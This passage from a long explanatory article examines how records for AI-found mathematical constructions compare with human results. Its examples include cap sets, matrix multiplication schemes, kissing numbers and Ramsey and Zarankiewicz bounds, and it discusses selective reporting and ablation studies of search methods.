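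It is also doubtful that 2.2203 was ever a record. In August 2024, a year before X-evolve, Croot and colleagues credited Eric Naslund with a bound of 2.2208 in an unpublished manuscript. Other mathematicians seem to have missed it. Hametner and Tyrrell gave 2.2203 as the current record in June 2026, and *The cap set constant*, an online table of bounds, stops at FunSearch's 2.2202. *Equilateral-triangle-free sets in finite planes* still used 2.2202 in November 2026, though a higher bound would have strengthened its result. Even the best human value at a given date, which a record is supposed to supply, can depend on the source one reads.

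### A record that someone can always beat

Hametner and Tyrrell's proof that every cap set leads to a better one is simple enough to follow with the four-point set in two dimensions. In 68 dimensions, the plain product of 34 copies of this set has 4³⁴ points. Their method divides the 68 coordinates into 17 blocks of four and forms 17 products, each with zeros in a different block. The blocks before the zeros hold one 16-point cap set, and the blocks after the zeros hold another. Each product has 4³² points, a sixteenth as many as the plain product, so the 17 products together have 17/16 as many.

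The two 16-point sets are chosen so that neither contains the zero point and no point of one sums to zero with a point of the other. If three points come from three different products, then in the block where the middle product has its zeros, the other two points have entries from different 16-point sets. Those entries cannot cancel, so the three points do not form a line. If exactly two of the points come from the same product, both are zero in that product's zero block and the third is not, so again the three points do not form a line.

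The same steps work for any cap set, so no single cap set can reach the exact value of the growth constant through products alone. Unlike in draughts, where a program that never loses has reached the top of the scale, nobody can reach the top here by exhibiting a set, so the holder of the record is always just the latest person to improve it.

### Naslund and Lu

Naslund's 2024 manuscript, *Lower bounds for the Shannon Capacity of Hypergraphs*, uses a concept from the theory of sending messages over noisy channels. Shannon capacity measures how fast the largest set of strings that avoids certain conflicts grows as the strings get longer. The growth constant is a quantity of this kind, with the lines as the conflicts. On September 8, 2026, Naslund announced a further improvement, to 2.22175.

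It is unclear whether AI helped with either bound, but Naslund was interested in such constructions before language models could do this sort of mathematics. According to *Erdős–Szemerédi 3-sunflower-free capacity*, a preprint of a 2017 paper by Naslund and Will Sawin cited an unpublished manuscript of Naslund's with a better construction for a closely related sunflower problem.

A sunflower here is three different sets in which anything that belongs to two of them belongs to all three. Sunflowers are connected to cap sets through the positions of zeros. In any given position, the three points of a line never have exactly two 0s. So if the three points have their zeros in three different sets of positions, those sets form a sunflower. If the sets of positions come from a family without sunflowers, three points with three different sets therefore never lie on a line.

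Lu's construction, from November 2026, starts with a sunflower-free family that Walter Deuber, Paul Erdős and three colleagues published in 1997. It works roughly like this:

1. Each pattern in the family becomes a row of slots. Two slots hold a single coordinate, and ten hold a whole block of seven coordinates, which gives 72 dimensions per row.
2. Fourteen rows form a closed loop. The rules for which row may follow which ensure that three points on a line must all have used the same loop.
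3. One slot in the loop holds an entire smaller copy of the construction, which has a slot for a smaller copy still, and so on. Each level adds 1,000 dimensions.
4. The sets that fill the seven-coordinate slots are allowed to contain lines. Lu deals with these lines at the end, by choosing the points for all the slots together, which leaves room for more points than removing the lines slot by slot.

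The sets in step 4 come from FunSearch. Lu deletes one coordinate from the 512-point cap set, which makes 160 pairs of points coincide. The resulting 160 points in seven dimensions make up most of a 182-point set for one type of slot. The other type uses the 200 points that are not among the 160 and do not complete a line with any two of them.

Lu's calculation needs an initial lower bound on the growth constant. A nine-point set in three dimensions, the same one that the rewritten priority function produced in the example above, shows that the constant is more than 2. The first round of the calculation raises this bound to 2.2289, already well above Naslund's value. Each later round uses the previous result, and after nine rounds the first 24 decimal places stop changing, giving 2.2292 to four places. A computer checks the result with exact whole-number arithmetic.

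Lu does not mention using AI, which is only weak evidence that none was involved. Either way, the construction depends on a mathematical idea about how to combine sets, and that idea improved the bound more than FunSearch's search for recipes had.

| Date | Who or what | Lower bound | Gain | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Pellegrino | 2.115 | 0.115 | 20 points in four dimensions |
| Soon after | Several mathematicians | 2.1955 | 0.081 | 112 points in six dimensions |
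| 1994 | Calderbank and Fishburn | 2.2101 | 0.015 | A better way to combine products |
| 2004 | Edel | 2.2174 | 0.007 | Recipes for merging many products |
| 2022 | Tyrrell | 2.2180 | 0.0006 | Recipes from a SAT solver, extended method |
| 2023 | FunSearch | 2.2202 | 0.0022 | Recipes from program search |
| By August 2024 | Naslund | 2.2208 | 0.0006 | Work on Shannon capacity |
| 2025 | X-evolve | 2.2203 | none | Longer recipes |
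| September 2026 | Naslund | 2.22175 | 0.001 | Announced improvement |
| November 2026 | Lu | 2.2292 | 0.0075 | Nested loops of sunflower-free patterns |

Lu's and Edel's gains were each more than three times as large as FunSearch's, and Calderbank and Fishburn's was larger still. The comparison is a little unfair to FunSearch, since gains may get harder as the bound rises, but Lu's came last and was still among the larger ones. The biggest gains since 1994 came with new ways of combining sets, while searches for better recipes, by SAT solver or language model, brought smaller gains within a method that people had already built.

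The table also fits the model of independent tries badly. In that model, *N* tries produce 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N* successive records on average, whatever the distribution of skill. The growth constant has had ten records, counting the starting value of 2, and the model needs about 12,000 tries to produce that many on average. A much simpler explanation is that people built on earlier results, so each new attempt started close to the previous record. Edel extended Calderbank and Fishburn's work, Tyrrell extended Edel's, FunSearch filled in Tyrrell's recipes, and Lu used FunSearch's points.

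This makes it hard to name the best human an AI would have to pass. In 2022 it was Tyrrell, with a SAT solver. FunSearch passed that mark in December 2023, and Naslund's manuscript was ahead again by August 2024. Lu has held the record since November 2026, with a construction that would look quite different without the 512 points FunSearch found.

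## What "best known" means in matrix multiplication and packing problems

Unlike cap set records, which all count the same thing, matrix multiplication records depend on the rules a method has to follow. The smallest known number of multiplications for two 4×4 matrices is 46, 47 or 48 depending on those rules, and AlphaEvolve's most publicised result is a record under only one set of them. Even where the rules are clear, as in sphere packing, a record can be easy to beat because few people have worked on the problem.

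### Strassen's seven multiplications

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Take two 2×2 matrices, the first with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the second with rows (e, f) and (g, h). Their product has the rows (ae + bg, af + bh) and (ce + dg, cf + dh), so the usual method needs eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

- p₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- p₂ = (c + d)e
- p₃ = a(f − h)
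- p₄ = d(g − e)
- p₅ = (a + b)h
- p₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- p₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The top row of the answer is then p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇ and p₃ + p₅, and the bottom row is p₂ + p₄ and p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆. For example, p₃ + p₅ is af − ah + ah + bh, and the ah terms cancel.

This takes many more additions than the usual method, but it saves work on large matrices because the letters can stand for matrices as well as numbers. In all seven products, the letters from the first matrix stand on the left and those from the second on the right, so the method still works when each letter is a matrix. A 4×4 matrix, for example, is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks. Strassen's method multiplies two such matrices with seven block products, each of which takes seven multiplications of numbers, for a total of 49 instead of the usual 64. Each further doubling of the size multiplies the count by seven again, so for *n*×*n*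 matrices the count grows as *n* to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.807, instead of *n*³. The work of adding blocks grows only as the square of the block size, so it matters less as the matrices get larger.

### The 48th multiplication

In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's. It was one of 14 matrix multiplication schemes that Novikov and colleagues improved. Applying the scheme recursively to blocks gives an exponent of log₄ 48, about 2.792. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices this way takes five levels of blocks, so the new scheme uses 48⁵ multiplications (about 255 million) and Strassen's uses 49⁵ (about 282 million), a saving of just under 10%.

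That comparison is fair only for matrices of complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. AlphaEvolve's scheme uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, points out that a complex multiplication takes three real ones. He therefore puts the true count for real 4×4 matrices between 50 and 144, depending on how many of the 48 products multiply two complex numbers.

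The disadvantage shrinks as the matrices grow, because the factor of three applies only once, at the bottom level, while the saving of one in 49 applies at every level. But in the worst case, 3 × 48ᵏ falls below 49ᵏ only when the number of levels, k, reaches 54. A matrix of that size has about 3 × 10³² rows, far too many for anyone to see the benefit in practice.

A different rule matters even more for the record. In 1968, the year before Strassen's paper, Shmuel Winograd published a trick for multiplying a row (a, b, c, d) by a column (e, f, g, h):

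ae + bf + cg + dh = (a + f)(b + e) + (c + h)(d + g) − ab − cd − ef − gh

The right-hand side has six products instead of four. But ab and cd depend only on the row, and ef and gh only on the column, so each product can be calculated once and reused for every entry in that row or column. For 4×4 matrices, the four rows take 8 multiplications, the four columns take another 8, and the 16 entries of the answer take two each, for a total of 48. Two years later, Abraham Waksman refined the trick to need only 46.

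Both methods require fb to equal bf. This is true of numbers, including complex ones, but usually false of matrices, so the letters can't stand for blocks. The methods therefore can't be applied recursively to save more multiplications, which is why researchers in fast matrix multiplication usually leave them out of the comparison with Strassen.

The kind of arithmetic matters too. DeepMind's AlphaTensor, from 2022, treated the search for a scheme as a one-player game whose board is a three-dimensional table of numbers encoding the multiplication of two matrices. Each move subtracts a table of the simplest possible kind, which corresponds to one multiplication in the scheme, and the aim is to reach all zeros in the fewest moves. For 4×4 matrices, AlphaTensor found a scheme with 47 multiplications, but it works only modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, because two unwanted copies of a term cancel there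 but not with ordinary numbers. AlphaTensor was built for this one family of problems, and Davis reports that DeepMind has conceded it was a dead end because the team could not extend it to other families.

Later in 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic converted AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme into one that does not use complex numbers. Their version works in any arithmetic that allows division by 2, so it covers the real matrices that Davis was worried about.

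| Year | Who or what | Multiplications for 4×4 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Winograd | 48 | Entries must commute, so no use on blocks |
| 1969 | Strassen | 49 | None |
| 1970 | Waksman | 46 | Entries must commute, so no use on blocks |
| 2022 | AlphaTensor | 47 | Arithmetic modulo 2 |
| 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 48 | Complex numbers |
| 2025 | Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic | 48 | Division by 2 |

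Novikov and colleagues describe their result as the "first improvement, after 56 years, over Strassen's algorithm in this setting". The claim holds if "this setting" means multiplying 4×4 complex matrices with a scheme that also works on blocks, which is the usual convention. AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme doesn't contradict it because that scheme uses a different arithmetic. Without the block requirement, the claim is wrong, since Waksman's 1970 method needed two fewer multiplications than the new scheme.

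Even under the usual convention, the 56 years apply only to 4×4 matrices. In 1978 Victor Pan found a scheme for 70×70 matrices with 143,640 multiplications. It also works on blocks and gives an exponent of 2.795, barely worse than AlphaEvolve's 2.792. A way to beat Strassen on large matrices had therefore existed for 47 years, and the 4×4 record stood for so long partly because it concerned a narrower question.

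### The exponent for very large matrices

Theorists mostly care about a different record, the exponent ω (omega). It is the lowest power of *n* that the number of operations needed to multiply *n*×*n* matrices can get arbitrarily close to as *n* grows. Strassen's method shows that ω is at most 2.807. By 1990 the bound was down to about 2.376, and it has fallen only slightly since. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives the two latest values from the traditional line of work as 2.371339 and 2.371177. The bound from AlphaEvolve's scheme is not close to these values.

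In autumn 2026 an AI system set a record for ω, and by a much larger margin. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results from an unreleased OpenAI model as of October 7, lists a proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The model wrote a mathematical argument showing that fast methods exist, without constructing any. It did not search for a scheme and have an evaluator count its multiplications.

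Pass then gave a construction, which starts from a way of getting several products for the price of fewer. Suppose someone has to multiply one polynomial, A, by each of the polynomials P₁, P₂ and so on up to P*c*₊₁. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Multiply A by the *c* differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, where z is the polynomials' variable.
2. Shift each result by one more power of z than the one before, and add them all up. Everything in the middle cancels, as in Strassen's p₃ + p₅, and only AP₁ − z*ᶜ*AP*c*₊₁ remains.
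3. If *c* is large enough, the two remaining pieces occupy different powers of z. AP₁ can then be read off directly, and the differences give the other products one after another.
4. There is now a gap of unused powers between the two pieces. Pass, following OpenAI's construction, hides part of one more product in the gap.

This makes *c* + 2 outputs from *c* multiplications. The price is that each polynomial becomes slightly longer. Pass repeats the trick in many variables, which multiplies the gain, and turns the result into a scheme for matrix blocks like Strassen's. For a given *c*, the method gets as close as one likes to this exponent:

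(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / log(1 + 2/*c*)

With *c* = 10, the formula gives 2.367, which is below the record that decades of work had produced. With *c* = 100, it gives 2.261. As *c* grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2 and the exponent approaches 9/4.

The upper bound is secure. Besides Pass, Amir Shpilka published *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) three weeks after the catalogue's date. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) also lists mathematicians who extended the bound from complex numbers to every field (a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide).

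On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected it to be 2. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he never expected proving any lower bound above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous problem in his field. OpenAI wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, reports that an outside rebuild of the proof had passed two separate checking programs by December 5.

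The computer-checked version covers the value of ω but leaves out the lower bound that OpenAI's paper states for each matrix size. For multiplying *n*×*n* matrices, that bound is *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For 4×4 matrices this means at least 12, which is far too low to show whether 48 is the best possible.

So the record for ω is settled, as draughts is, while the 4×4 record is still open. Neither result helps much with the other. Pass calls his own algorithm "galactic", meaning it is faster only on inputs far too large for any real computer. A claim that AI "broke the record for matrix multiplication" could refer to saving one multiplication out of 49, or to settling a question that theorists had worked on since 1969.

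### The kissing number in eleven dimensions

The kissing problem has much simpler rules. The goal is to find the largest number of balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions, six coins fit around a seventh. In three dimensions the answer is 12, though Isaac Newton and the mathematician David Gregory disagreed about whether a 13th ball might fit, and nobody settled this until 1953. The exact answer is known only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24.

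A proposed arrangement is valid if the points where the outer balls touch the central one are all at least 60 degrees apart, as seen from the centre. A computer can check all 182,106 pairs of points in an arrangement of 604 balls almost instantly.

*Improved Lower Bounds for Kissing Numbers in Dimensions 25 Through 31* (2016) gives 582 as the record in eleven dimensions. The mathematician Mikhail Ganzhinov later raised it to 592 by considering only highly symmetric arrangements, which made the search much smaller. AlphaEvolve found 593 in 2025. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that agents then reached 594 on EinsteinArena, a platform where AI agents post solutions, discuss them and build on one another's work. The team behind the platform then had agents extend that arrangement to 604 points. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number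 Constructions* (2026) credits another multi-agent system, The Station, with exact versions of 604-point arrangements and with theorems about their structure.

The upper bound is 868. Davis worked out that AlphaEvolve's extra ball closed 0.36% of the gap between 592 and 868. By the same measure, the agents' 11 further balls closed another 4%.

Ganzhinov, who held the previous record in eleven dimensions, told HIIT after AlphaEvolve beat it by one that the bound was "still quite weak" and that he expected it to go well beyond 600 (*Researcher cracks new 'kissing number' bounds*). It has since passed 600. His assessment is a good reason to think the old record was weak, so beating it by one is not strong evidence that the AI has passed the best that people can do.

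Cohn and Li have kept a table of kissing number bounds up to date since publishing *Improved kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions* (2024). The upper bound is 8% above the lower one in ten dimensions, 44% above in eleven and 61% above in twelve. A large gap can mean that the best arrangement is still to be found, or that the proof behind the upper bound is crude, and we can't tell which from the table.

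The age of a record is not a reliable guide to how hard it is to beat, either. In dimensions 17 to 21, Cohn and Li beat records that John Leech had held since 1967, about as long as Strassen's 49 had stood. They used an idea that they say sounds superficial at first.

In dimensions 19 to 21, the old arrangement includes points with eight coordinates equal to 1 or −1 and the rest equal to 0. Each of these points has an even number of minus signs. Cohn and Li used an odd number instead, which gives as many points as before but makes room for new ones.

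One candidate for a new point has coordinates that are all equal and positive. In this scaling, two points are far enough apart if the products of their matching coordinates add up to 4 or less. If the old points have an even number of minus signs, some have none, so all eight of their nonzero coordinates are positive and the sum is too large. If the number is odd, every old point has at least one minus sign, so at most seven of the products are positive and at least one is negative, which keeps the sum at or below 4 in these dimensions.

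So at least one more ball fits, and by choosing the signs of the new points carefully, Cohn and Li fitted many more. In 21 dimensions, they raised the record from 27,720 balls to 29,768. Their proof needs no computer, and mathematicians could have found it decades earlier. Few people seem to have looked in the right place, perhaps because Leech's arrangements came from an exceptionally beautiful 24-dimensional one and looked hard to improve.

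Interest in the problem has since grown. *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026) describes new lower bounds in several dimensions where the bounds had not changed for decades. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* reports improvements in 19 dimensions from a single investigation by AI agents. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026) singles out eleven dimensions as fruitful for AI searches, although people and AI systems had by then improved the bounds in many others. The earlier records were probably not at the limit of human ability, since they were broken so quickly once people and AI systems started paying attention.

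### Which attempts become public

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. They report that it matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%, which suggests that it fell short on the remaining 5%. Davis takes the 75% to include the problems on which AlphaEvolve beat the best known result, which would mean that it fell short on 25%. The first reading fits the original wording better, but nobody outside the team could check, because the list published with the paper included only the problems on which AlphaEvolve had set a record.

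Of these 13 problems, Davis counted seven in elementary geometry, five in real analysis and one in combinatorics. If 13 problems are 20% of the total, there were about 65, so the team left most of them unnamed. The team said it left out the matches "to avoid clutter", which Davis calls a lame justification. He asked for the full list, with the number of attempts, the human time and the computing power behind each result, for failures as well as successes.

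The kissing number shows why a list of attempts matters. Davis wondered whether the AlphaEvolve team had tried only dimension eleven or several others too. An improvement in a single attempt would be impressive, but one in 20 attempts would look more like luck. HIIT's headline described Ganzhinov as "besting AI" because he also holds the records in two other dimensions. Without such a list, it is hard to know whether AlphaEvolve failed in those dimensions or was never run on them.

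Matches also need more explanation than a percentage can give. Novikov and colleagues note that many of the constructions AlphaEvolve matched are probably optimal. If so, no system could have beaten them, and the matches don't show how much better than people AlphaEvolve might have been. Other matches may involve no search. In Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta's *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2026), AlphaEvolve solved the two smallest cases of a well-known family of problems by writing out an answer that the language model had memorized.

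Half a year later, Georgiev and colleagues addressed much of Davis's complaint. They named all 67 problems in their study, including those on which AlphaEvolve did not reach the best known result, and released code for some of the experiments. They report that AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known construction in most cases and improved on it in several. It fell short on the grid problem described earlier, for example, until the team gave it a hint. More generally, it did poorly on problems that had no smooth score to optimize.

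They also concede that human experts could probably have matched some of the improvements with more traditional methods. They emphasise that AlphaEvolve can work on many problems without an expert on each. That ability is valuable because it reduces the expert effort needed to make progress, but it doesn't show that AlphaEvolve has passed the best human on any one problem.

### Ramsey numbers

Nagda and colleagues studied problems about groups of people in which any two either know each other or don't. The Ramsey number R(*r*,*s*) is the smallest group size that guarantees either *r* people who all know one another or *s* people who are all strangers. If five people sit at a round table and each knows only their two neighbours, no three of them all know one another and no three are all strangers. So R(3,3) is at least 6, and it is exactly 6. Proving a lower bound takes only one such example,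 so these problems suit AlphaEvolve well.

Nagda and colleagues raised nine lower bounds. Five rose by one, for example R(3,13) from 60 to 61. The others rose by three to six, with the largest gain in R(4,19), from 213 to 219. One of these larger gains suggests that attention mattered here too. The old bound of 205 for R(4,18) followed from the bounds for neighbouring cases rather than from a search for that case, and AlphaEvolve's direct search reached 209.

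Most of the other old bounds came from computer searches, often ones that a person had designed for a few cases. Some reached the standard survey only as personal communications, without the method that produced them. So it is impossible to know how many human or automated attempts were made to find each old value, and a record depends heavily on that number.

The paper's table of results lists 74 Ramsey numbers, with AlphaEvolve's bound given for 35 and left blank for 39. Its colours mark a bound as optimal, equal to the best known or new, with no colour for a bound that fell short. One of the blanks is R(5,5), the most famous open case, where the lower bound of 43 dates from 1989. The main text does not explain whether AlphaEvolve failed on the blank cases or was never run on them. Its rate of matching or beating the record is 47% if it was run on all 39 and failed, and 100% if it was run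 on none of them.

Nagda and colleagues published the graphs behind the new bounds and the search programs that AlphaEvolve wrote. A program that worked for one Ramsey number did not work for others, even with a lot of extra time. The nine records therefore involved nine separate searches, all using a scoring rule chosen by a person.

### Zarankiewicz numbers

*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative report and describes one of the cheapest experiments. The researchers used OpenEvolve, a free imitation of AlphaEvolve, to fill a rectangular grid with as many ones as possible, and zeros elsewhere, so that no three rows and three columns had ones at all nine of their intersections. They tried 51 grid sizes, at $15 to $30 each, and reported the outcome for every one.

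For 44 of these sizes, nobody knew the exact answer, and Bhan and colleagues believe that nobody had published a specific lower bound either. In three cases, OpenEvolve's grid reached the known upper bound, which proves that the grid is optimal. An 11×21 grid, for example, can hold at most 116 ones. The other 41 grids are records mainly because they appear to be the first published for their sizes.

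Mathematicians already knew the exact answers for the remaining seven sizes, so these served as a test. OpenEvolve reached the right number in four and fell short in three. Seven cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they make it likely that a good number of the 41 new records are also below the true maximum. It is also possible, as Bhan and colleagues point out, that many of the 41 are optimal and the upper bounds are too high. Without the seven test cases, a reader would have seen 44 records out of 44 and no sign of a weakness.

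| Report | Problems | Beat the best known | Matched it | Fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novikov and colleagues | More than 50 | About 20% | About 75% | Not listed |
| Georgiev and colleagues | 67 | "Several" | Most | Listed by problem |
| Nagda and colleagues | 35 shown, 39 blank | 9 | 26 | None shown |
| Bhan and colleagues, answer known | 7 | Impossible | 4 | 3 |
| Bhan and colleagues, answer unknown | 44 | 44, with no earlier bound | None | Cannot be known |

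These rates depend too much on the choice of problems to be a sound way to rank the systems. Suppose AlphaEvolve beats the record on 13 of 65 problems, or 20%. If the team adds another 65 problems whose best known answers are already optimal, the rate falls to 10% although the system hasn't changed. If the team picks only problems that nobody has worked on, the rate rises towards 100%.

A success rate describes the distribution of results across problems. A rate of 20% across 65 problems compares AlphaEvolve with a different record holder on each problem and gives no information about the second-best person on any of them.

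## Whether a record shows ability or search

A sceptic can accept all these records as genuine and still doubt that they reflect much mathematical skill. On this view, people framed each problem well, paid for a lot of computing and kept the best of a huge number of tries. Similarly, anyone who rolls ten dice often enough will eventually get ten sixes without any skill.

One way to test this is to change one part of a system and see how much the results change. Researchers have done this with the search procedure, the formulation of the problem and the language model.

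### A simpler search

AlphaEvolve and its imitators use a lot of machinery to decide which programs to keep and which to show the model next. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested whether this machinery helps on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so they compared two very simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open system of the same type. They gave each method the same prompt, with very few hints, and a budget of $20 per problem for Google's Gemini 2.5 models.

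Random sampling sends the model the same prompt up to 2,000 times and keeps the best result, so no program influences any other. Sequential sampling asks for 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran without crashing, adds them and their scores to the prompt, and asks for 20 more. After ten rounds it starts from scratch. Favouring the better programs when writing new ones is the core of what FunSearch and AlphaEvolve do, and neither sampling method does this.

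| Problem | Numbers in an answer | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality | 3 | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points | 22 | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Distance ratio, 16 points | 32 | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Circle packing, 26 circles | 78 | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
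| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | 11 per ball | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | No limit | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | No limit | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | No limit | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | No limit | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |

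All three methods tied on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, random sampling beat ShinkaEvolve twice and lost five times, while sequential sampling won four and lost three. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem because the experiments were expensive, and results vary from run to run. The simple methods are not clearly better, but ShinkaEvolve's extra machinery brought no clear advantage at this budget. Gideoni and colleagues found something similar outside mathematics, where both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten tasks from a benchmark of hard optimization problems.

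This helps the sceptic less than it might seem, because all the methods used the same family of models. If 2,000 independent answers to one prompt do nearly as well as evolution, evolution adds little, and more of the credit belongs to the model that wrote the answers and the people who posed the problem. Some also belongs to ordinary numerical software, since a program can use its five minutes of running time to search for good numbers itself.

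### Where $20 was not enough

Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve, probably for far less money, on the first four problems in the table, where an answer consists of at most 78 numbers. It fell short on the other five, where an answer can run to hundreds or thousands of numbers. Nine problems are too few to establish a rule, but the results suggest that a good model and $20 are enough when the answer is short.

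The gap is widest for the kissing number in eleven dimensions. ShinkaEvolve fitted 402 balls around the central one, both simple methods fitted 438, and AlphaEvolve fitted 593. Mathematicians had already reached 592. Gideoni and colleagues leave AlphaEvolve out of their rankings because nobody outside Google knows its budget, which they think was much higher, and because it probably had more expert hints.

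Any of these differences, or AlphaEvolve's way of searching, could explain the missing 155 balls. Models asked for a kissing arrangement often write out the points directly instead of extending a known arrangement, at least in their first answer. AlphaEvolve's search programs start from the best arrangement found so far, which random sampling cannot do. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that with enough money all methods would probably reach the same limit, but their kissing results don't support this.

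For evidence from larger budgets, they cite *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), a Google DeepMind study in which a very simple system did about as well as an elaborate one at hundreds of dollars per experiment. Those systems were searching for proofs, though. A proof either passes the checker or fails, so an evolutionary search may have less to build on than it does with a kissing arrangement, which can improve one ball at a time.

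### A better formulation

In at least one case, the formulation made a much bigger difference than the search. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. It multiplies the distance from zero beyond which the function is never negative by the corresponding distance for the transform. For functions that meet two technical conditions, this product can't fall below some constant, and the problem is to find that constant. The product for any such function is an upper bound on the constant, so a function with a small product is a construction.

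The usual approach builds the function from a fixed list of polynomials, each multiplied by a bell curve, and searches for the best weights. AlphaEvolve used the first four polynomials on the list, as mathematicians had before it, and lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. ShinkaEvolve and the two simple methods also reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed the first eight polynomials and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. All three methods now reached 0.3482 for the same $20. Changing the formulation lowered the bound roughly twenty times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had.

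They also made some search spaces smaller. When they limited each circle's radius to 0.1 in the packing problem, all three methods ended at 2.514, well below the usual 2.636. A restriction can be expected to lower the best result, but the agreement between three different methods is useful evidence, as would happen if the formulation set a ceiling and each method reached it.

Circle packing also shows how the formulation of a problem can make the search easier. A packing of 26 circles takes 78 numbers, because each circle has two coordinates and a radius. But once the centres are in place, standard software can calculate the best radii exactly, so the search has to find only 52 numbers. Each radius can be at most the distance from the circle's centre to the nearest side, and any two radii can add up to at most the distance between their centres. Finding the radii with the largest total under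 these limits is a routine task called linear programming. Random sampling missed ShinkaEvolve's best packing in the study's main test, but reached it in an earlier version of the study, using a helper function for the radii.

Hints in the prompt can also make a system look better than it is. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for this problem includes the best known value and advice such as putting larger circles near the middle. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three without the advice. The same advice made both simple methods slightly worse, perhaps because ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote it to correct their own system's typical mistakes.

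People chose the formulation in all of these experiments, which is the sceptic's best evidence, but agents have started to choose formulations too. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* describes an agent on EinsteinArena that was working on the kissing number. It wrote its own scoring formula, found in tests that it worked much better, and switched to it, which led to the arrangement of 594 balls. An agent then got from 594 to 604 by looking for extensions in a larger algebraic space, which is the same kind of step as going from four polynomials to eight.

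*Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* reports similar behaviour from Qiushi Engine, the multi-agent system that produced the new bounds in 19 dimensions. Its constructions use several mathematical ideas, such as moving whole layers of balls together or replacing the codes that set the signs of the coordinates.

Other studies found that automated systems still need help at this point. In *Towards Learning-Guided Discovery of Extremal Geometric Constructions* (2026), a search raised the lower bound for unit-square stabbing to 20/13 (about 1.54), which was already a record. More computing would not have raised it further, because the search could not leave the region where it had started. An expert then supplied a staircase-shaped template, and the bound rose to 14/9 (about 1.56). *SwarmResearch* (2026) describes a team of coding agents that beat evolutionary systems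 by planning experiments at a higher level, which is some evidence that the search procedure matters. However, the agents' ideas tended to be variations on known approaches.

### A search without a language model

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested the model's contribution by replacing it in FunSearch with a program that changed the code at random. The program inserted a new variable, set it to the result of a random operation, such as a sum or a logarithm, and sometimes deleted or swapped existing operations. The team tuned it so that it could in principle reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, and repeatedly had to add missing operations by hand.

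FunSearch completed I(15,10), a list of 3,003 recipes, in two runs out of five with about two million programs. Random changes to the programs never got past 2,763 recipes, even after more than 50 million programs. StarCoder, a free model with 15 billion parameters, did better than random changes but never completed the list. So using a model clearly made the search more efficient, and a better model improved it further.

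Still, Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that the random changes did better than they expected. A short calculation suggests that this search, which used no language model, may have beaten the best human result of the time, Tyrrell's bound of 2.2180. In the 450-dimensional construction, a little over 2,200 of the 3,003 recipes are enough to beat that bound. If the best random run levelled off close to 2,763, its list would give a bound of about 2.219.

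That is a strong point for the sceptic, but the random search had a large advantage because it worked in the small, symmetric search space that the team had found by reading an earlier program the language model wrote.

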